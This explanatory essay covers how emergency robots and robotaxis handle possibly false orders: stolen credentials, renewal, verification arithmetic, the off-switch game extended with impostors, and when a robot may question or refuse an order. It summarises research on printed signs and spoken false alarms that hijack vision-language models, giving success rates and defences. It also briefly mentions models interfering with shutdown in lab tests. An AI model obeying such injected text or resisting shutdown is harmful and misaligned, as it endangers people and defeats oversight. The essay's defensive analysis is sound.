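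Expiry offers little protection if a thief can renew the order. California's statute, as published by FindLaw, lets "an emergency response official" extend a closure and doesn't require a different official from the one who ordered it, so a thief could keep an area closed by renewing the order from the same stolen account. Requiring a second officer for renewals would be easy, since by then there has been time to find one. If the order withdraws a rescue robot, even a short expiry may be too long for the trapped worker, and if the order was genuine, automatic return could send the robot back into the danger.

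A notice works only if it reaches someone who can recognise a false order, by a route the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker has hacked the captain's e-mail account, they can delete a notice sent there. A message on the incident's radio channel would be better, because everyone working at the fire would hear it.

Two minutes after the alert went out in Hawaii, the agency's director told the governor that it was false. Three minutes later the agency cancelled it. The cancellation stopped equipment from repeating the alert, but it didn't recall the messages already on people's phones or include an all-clear. The agency had no correction ready and didn't send one until 38 minutes after the alert. Wiley adds that the governor couldn't post on Twitter sooner because he didn't know his password.

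Cancelling a withdrawal order could likewise stop it from reaching more robots but leave those that had already withdrawn in the west yard. A site therefore needs a prepared order to send them back, and should practise using it. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, the agency's changes included correction templates, and other agencies were advised to run regular tests in a closed environment.

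The officer who cancels the order must also block the stolen account, or the thief can send the order again. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* warns that revoking a user's access may not take effect until the user next tries to use it. The cancellation should travel by a separate route where possible. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes an unfixed flaw in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, another four-legged robot, that could let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep him from regaining control.

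Cancellation also gives attackers a way to send robots back toward a fire. If either of two other officers can cancel a genuine withdrawal, and each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker can do this is 1.99 percent. After a cancellation, a robot should probably wait somewhere harmless until its operator decides what to do, unless somebody needs it back at once.

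A *tamper-evident log* makes changes to old records detectable. One way is to put a hash of each entry in the next one, so that altering an entry breaks the chain after it. The log doesn't stop orders from being carried out. According to Softpedia's *Misused a former coworker's credentials*, police in Austin traced the suspect through an address in the server logs, but only after he had allegedly disabled more than 100 cars. The account name alone would have pointed to the wrong person. An administrator who can delete the whole log can still hide what happened. This is a reason to require two people for deletion, which is an option in the NIST control reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*.

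### Obeying first and checking afterwards

Under one proposal, the robot obeys at once while someone verifies the order, which avoids the delay of checking first. NIST allows for something similar in computer systems. When human life is at risk, chosen staff may override the access controls, and the system records the override for later review.

Whether this works for a robot depends on how soon a false order does harm. With *p* again the probability that the order is genuine, let *V* be the number of minutes it takes to verify it. Delaying a genuine order does harm *m* per minute. A false order does a one-off harm *H* as soon as the robot obeys, plus *h* for every minute the robot is away. If the robot takes as long to return as it spent leaving, it is away for 2*V* minutes. Obeying first is better when

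(1 − *p*)(*H*/*V* + 2*h*) < *pm*.

For a robotaxi ordered to leave a few streets, *H* is close to zero, so the time needed for verification no longer affects the decision. With *h* = 1 and *m* = 10, the car should obey before verifying whenever the order has more than about a 17 percent chance of being genuine. If the order was false, the passenger loses a few minutes.

Robot 18 is a harder case because obeying can do immediate harm. Suppose the worker is climbing over wreckage when the robot takes away his light, so that *H* = 50, and that *h* and *m* are both 10. If verification takes three minutes, the robot should obey before checking only if the order is at least 79 percent likely to be genuine. If a dispatcher can confirm the order in half a minute, the threshold rises to 92 percent, because waiting does little harm. These harm values are invented, but whenever obeying does immediate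 harm, a faster check weakens the case for obeying first.

Some orders, such as cutting a robot's motors when it is above someone on a stairway, do all their harm before anyone can make a phone call. Patrol robots can return to a storehouse after five minutes away, but goods stolen in that time may never be recovered. Emergency data requests can also cause irreversible harm, because a company can't take back a customer's address once a criminal has it.

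The verifier's question also matters. If the captain herself is corrupt, she will confidently confirm the order when called back. Asking a dispatcher or another officer whether a tank is really at risk tests the reason for the order, which a stolen key doesn't establish. That person may be relying on the same false report, so it is best to ask someone who can see the tank.

The check may also go unanswered. After Hawaii's alert, so many people called the agency that some couldn't get through, and the agency needed two attempts to reach federal officials. If robots automatically returned after five minutes without confirmation, they would go back into a real disaster if it had blocked the phone lines. For most robots, an unverified withdrawal should stay in force until it expires or someone cancels it. If a robot is with a trapped worker, the operator could have a second robot, if one is available,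 take its place before it leaves.

Repeated false orders may also make operators distrust real ones. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that Hawaii's false alert had damaged the credibility of later alerts. An operator who has reversed three false withdrawals may be slower to let the robots leave the fourth time. An attacker who wants robots to stay in a burning building could send the first three orders to cause that delay.

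## Whether the robot should judge the order itself

The thief's withdrawal order in the chemical plant fire passed every check because it carried a genuine captain's signature. But robot 18's camera showed a trapped worker beside it, and a captain who knew about him would probably have mentioned him in the order. A robot that compared orders with its surroundings might have recognized this one as false. But it could also refuse a true withdrawal order, and the tank might really have been about to explode.

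The best argument for letting the robot judge is that credentials are least useful where many emergencies happen. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, point out that authentication requires a known set of trusted people, such as the members of a household, and that this assumption does not hold on public streets and in disaster zones. A passer-by who shouts that the floor is giving way may well be right, but has no credentials for the robot to check. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot must decide whether an instruction is appropriate, given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission.

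A robot may also have better evidence than the person giving the order. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) models a team of robots whose controlling program has accepted a false report that certain squares on the map are blocked. The report sounds official but includes no physical evidence. Any robot that scans one of the squares can show that the square is clear.

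The best argument against letting the robot judge the order is that people often order a robot out because of something it can't detect. The captain may have heard from the control room that pressure is rising in a tank behind a wall. A robot that relied on its own sensors would find nothing wrong and stay. Its judgement is also likely to be worst when the order matters most. Smoke may have covered its camera, or it may have been ordered out because of a fault, such as software that mistook a firefighter for a pillar, and the same software would then be judging whether to stop.

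For stop orders on a level floor, the case against letting the robot judge the order seems much stronger. Withdrawal orders are harder, because the robot may have evidence that the sender lacks.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot gains by letting a person overrule it. In the model, the robot considers an action, such as carrying on with its work. It can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to stop it, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

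Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with switching off counted as zero. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but is uncertain about *U*. The person knows *U* but can't write it down for the robot in advance.

Acting alone is worth the mean of *U*, written E[*U*], and switching off is worth nothing. A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0,

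E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Deferring is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose *U* has an 80 percent chance of being +10 and a 20 percent chance of being −20. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring is worth 8, because the person lets the good action go ahead and blocks the bad one.

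The robot gains by deferring because the person's decision carries information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a lightning strike, which can also switch a robot off but is unrelated to whether the action was good. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would never do better by deferring than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

### Adding an impostor

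The published game has no impostor. The extension below adds one and is not part of the paper's analysis.

Let *q* be the probability that the controller is an impostor who always orders a stop. An impostor's order carries no information about whether the robot should stop, and obeying it reduces the outcome to zero. With the same numbers, deferring is worth 8(1 − *q*), which is more than 4 when *q* is below one half.

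That tolerance for impostors is surprisingly high. When *q* is one half, five in six stop orders are false, because the impostor always orders a stop and the genuine controller does so only a fifth of the time. The robot still breaks even by obeying, since obeying a genuine order prevents a loss of 20 and obeying a false one causes an average loss of 4. The earlier rule for obeying doubtful orders, *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), gives the same break-even point, with one order in six genuine.

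The tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes surer that its action is good.

| Probability that *U* is +10 (otherwise −20) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a genuine controller | Deferring is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An impostor also does more damage if he orders a stop only when carrying on would be worth +10. Deferring is then worth 8 − 10*q*, and the limit in the first row falls from 50 to 40 percent.

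A false withdrawal order can be worse than a false stop, because the impostor also chooses where the robot goes. If the destination makes the outcome −20, deferring is worth 8(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, and the limit on *q* falls to about 14 percent. This is another reason to require more proof before a robot moves than before it stops. Signed orders and second approvals lower *q*, which lets a robot defer without judging the order itself.

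### Where the assumptions fail

The game assumes that the person knows *U*. The captain outside the pump hall may not know that robot 18 is next to a worker, so even a genuine order from her could be a mistake. She can also make mistakes under pressure. If she stops 38 percent of good actions and allows 27 percent of bad ones, deferring in the first example is worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting alone.

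Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot never disables its off switch when the person is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

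The robot's uncertainty also has to be accurate. If a robot were 99 percent sure that carrying on was right when only 80 percent was justified, and *q* were 10 percent, it would ignore orders that it should obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

An attacker could also exploit the robot's estimate of *q*. If the robot adjusts this estimate based on the orders it receives, a few absurd orders sent in the captain's name could cause it to treat her next order as false. Attackers could therefore block genuine orders to a robot that ignores suspected impostors.

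In the published game, the robot learns about *U* only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might do better to disable its switch, gather more information and then decide. A robot with a camera and a gas sensor has such sources, so the game gives less support for deference in a burning building than its main theorem suggests. The game also assumes that waiting for the person does no harm, which may not be true at a fire.

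These results are mainly useful to designers. When someone presses Spot's emergency stop, the hardware and software cut the robot's power without calculating *U*.

### Officers' hand signals

Drivers are expected to recognise a police officer by sight and follow her signals, but driverless cars have trouble doing so. In its December 2025 letter, SFMTA wrote that motorcycle officers and traffic-control officers frequently report cars pulling around them as they try to close a lane. The agency added that these incidents are difficult to document.

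Police in other cities have had similar problems. In *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), a report by the American police research organisation PERF, San Francisco's deputy police chief Nicole Jones describes a Waymo that stopped for a motorcycle officer and then drove around the officer into a motorcade's lane. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police says one of the main problems with Waymo cars there is that they respond inconsistently to traffic control. Cruise's cars, which used to operate in Austin, kept approaching officers directing traffic until the officers feared for their safety.

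Waymo said in Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) that its cars can stop when officers use appropriate hand signals. Both accounts may be true, because a car can recognize most signals and still miss some. The police officials PERF interviewed also said they had not found driverless cars more dangerous to the public than human drivers.

The available figures don't show how often the cars fail. Between July 2024 and March 2026, the city of Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymo cars and deemed about a third of them safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Nobody has published how many signals the cars obeyed.

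The problem is most serious when several cars block the way at once. After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Minutes later, firefighters who had set up a corridor for ambulances found four or five more Waymo cars stacked at an intersection, with ambulances backing up behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters tried to direct the cars with hand signals. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* reports that local first responders later listed misunderstood hand signals among their problems with driverless cars.

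Officials said the car that blocked the ambulance did not significantly hinder the response, and an officer moved it within two minutes of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). If the intersection had been full of such cars, a signal they all understood would have cleared them much faster than an officer moving each one.

Making cars better at obeying people in uniform would also make them easier to fool, since anyone can buy a high-visibility jacket and a traffic cone. Burbano and colleagues tested a program that helps a drone find a particular police car. When they added police lettering to images of a civilian car, the program mistook it for the police car about 92 percent of the time. Without the lettering, the version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o never made that mistake.

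Human drivers also obey people in reflective jackets without asking for identification, but a disguise that works on one robotaxi will probably work on every other car running the same software.

The response should therefore depend on what the signal asks for. A car on an ordinary street can stop for almost anyone who steps out with a raised hand, as a human driver would. If the person waves it through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road, a remote operator should quickly check the camera image and whether the city has reported an emergency there before the car obeys.

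### Signs and voices mistaken for orders

Some newer robots use a *vision-language model*, an AI that takes in pictures and text and produces a plan. The model receives both the operator's command and any writing visible in the room as input, so it may treat a note on a table as an order.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested three models on photographs of a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. A printed note on the table was meant to change the plan. The researchers ran 5,670 trials, some with a harmless note, and tested three defences. The results table gives the share of trials in which the malicious note succeeded.

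| Model | No defence | Instruction to ignore text in the scene | Second check of the plan | Text masked in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that posed as messages from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked best. They succeeded in 57 to 80 percent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had worded the command, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read both instructions and given priority to the wrong one.

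Masking all text stopped every attack, but it would be a poor choice for a robot in a burning plant, which may need to read door numbers, exit signs and warnings on gas cylinders. The trials used still photographs and older models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current robot would obey such a note. The success of attacks that claimed false authority is more worrying for emergency orders, because a genuine withdrawal order also claims authority and urgency.

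Burbano and colleagues tested their attack in a flight simulator and on a small robotic car, as well as on photographs. In the simulator, a sign declaring a debris-covered roof safe diverted a drone there in 92 percent of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. The car was tested with another vehicle directly in front of it. A printed sign made GPT-4o choose to drive on in about 88 to 93 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent without a sign. With InternVL, the sign raised the rate from 17 percent to between 42 and 54 percent. In one example, GPT-4o identified the danger of a collision in its explanation but still recommended moving forward because of the sign.

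A false sign can also affect robots that never come near it. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, inserted malicious text into the observations of one robot in a simulated kitchen. The text also affected the robot's teammates, because the language model chose actions for the whole team in a single request. Making a separate request for each robot reduced the attack's success but did not eliminate it. They tested one small model with five runs per attack, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. At a plant where robots share a planner, one false evacuation notice could make them all withdraw.

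### Why more suspicion costs genuine warnings

Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested the dispute over judgement more directly in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. They gave four models simulated household tasks and added short false alarms to the transcript of the robot's microphone audio. Some alarms were orders to stop, and others reported hazards.

Averaged over all the models and defences, a single false alarm stopped the robot in about 2 to 34 percent of trials, depending on the phrase. In longer conversations, the rate reached 98.3 percent in the worst case. Two different alarms worked at least twice as well as the same alarm repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence, as people probably would if two strangers reported a fire.

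The researchers then tried seven sets of instructions to the models, including one to distrust all audio, one to require a registered voice, and one to ask for visual confirmation. Every set that reduced false stops also reduced the response to genuine hazards. Some models stopped less often but kept acknowledging the alarm or waiting, so the work still didn't get done.

This is good evidence that prompts alone can't make these models tell true alarms from false ones, though it doesn't prove that no robot can. False alarms about hazards that a camera could check mostly did badly at fooling the models. One about a fault inside a motor worked better, though a temperature sensor on the motor would have exposed it. Judging an order helps when the robot's sensors can check the reason given for it, but many genuine emergencies start where the robot has no sensor.

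Separating the operator's commands from background speech also helped. False alarms succeeded in 2 to 4 percent of trials when the commands arrived as trusted text and only background speech came through the microphone, compared with 5 to 14 percent when both came through audio. Steinberg and Gal conclude that the problem should be fixed in the robot's architecture and that unauthenticated speech should not go straight into the model that chooses the robot's actions.

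*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes such an architecture. A person signs a mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and times. The language model can propose any action, but one program checks each one against the mission and another checks whether it is physically safe. Text in the camera images cannot change the destination. In 240 attacks on two models, the models followed the false instruction 109 times, and the check against the mission blocked all 109 resulting actions.

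The result is preliminary and doesn't include tests on a working robot, but it is plausible because the check compares actions with a fixed list and doesn't need to interpret the sign. For the same reason, the check would stop the robot from acting on a genuine notice that the destination had closed. A site using this design would need to include emergency stops and withdrawals in every mission, or the check could block a real evacuation. The check would also accept a new mission signed with a stolen key.

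### Stop circuits, questions and refusals

A designer can keep the model out of the decision, let it question an order, or let it refuse.

| Design | If the order is false | If the order is genuine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stop circuit | The robot stops | The robot stops even if the model has failed | Cannot make the robot withdraw |
| The model may question an order but not refuse it | Someone may catch the order before the robot leaves | The robot obeys, perhaps after a short delay | The impostor may answer the question |
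| The model may refuse | The robot may stay where it is | The robot may also stay | A mistaken or manipulated model can overrule everyone |

A stop command should work whether or not the model controlling the robot follows it. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. With two versions of the GR00T model, the instruction determined which task the robot did, but not whether it acted. None of the safeguards in the study stopped a robot from starting when the scene made the requested task impossible. The paper calls for robots to hold still by default and for each trained model to be tested separately. In other laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

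A separate circuit avoids these problems by cutting power to the motors regardless of the model's output. Spot's lockout button and the safety relays on cranes already work this way. But a legged robot on a stairway needs software to keep its balance while it halts, and on some robots that software is a learned model. The designer can still route the halt command around the language model, so that nothing written on a sign or said to the robot can override it.

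A withdrawal can also bypass the language model. An ordinary navigation program could check a signed order and follow a stored route to the west yard. But if the route is blocked or a worker depends on the robot, a more flexible system would be useful, and asking a question can help.

The robot could report that a worker beside it will lose his light if it leaves, and ask for confirmation. It should ask the plant's operator or another officer, not the sender, and leave if no answer comes within a short time limit. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the person's answer, but waiting indefinitely during a fire would in effect be refusing the order.

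Questioning an order usually does much less harm than refusing it. In an example with invented numbers, the robot's check flags 60 percent of false withdrawal orders and 5 percent of genuine ones. Obeying a false order does 50 units of harm, ignoring a genuine one does 200, and delaying a genuine one does 10 per minute.

If the robot refuses every flagged order, it saves an average of 30 units per false order and loses 10 per genuine one, so refusing is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of all orders are false. If it asks instead and gets a correct answer in 20 seconds, it still saves 30 units per false order but loses only about 0.17 per genuine one. Asking is worthwhile even if only about one order in 180 is false. The advantage shrinks if the person answering is often wrong or unavailable, but asking can also expose an honest mistake by a genuine captain.

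Robots also shouldn't carry out certain orders as given. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and explain the danger, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly instead. Offering the dolly seems best, because the supervisor may not know the robot's load limit.

A robot with too little charge to reach the west yard could likewise report this and suggest a nearer place. It should also avoid people on the way out, as the European rules already require. In both cases, the robot accepts the decision to withdraw and only reports a problem with carrying it out or adjusts how it does so. Deciding that the captain is wrong about the tank would mean questioning the decision itself, and a robot in the pump hall will rarely have the evidence to do that.

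The strongest remaining case for letting a robot refuse is a situation like robot 18's, where a false order could lead to someone's death and nobody answers the robot's question. Even then, the plant doesn't have to leave the choice to a model. When the robot reaches the trapped worker, the operator could mark the robot as needed by a person, so that any later withdrawal requires a second officer's approval. If the building might collapse, the operator could remove the mark in advance.
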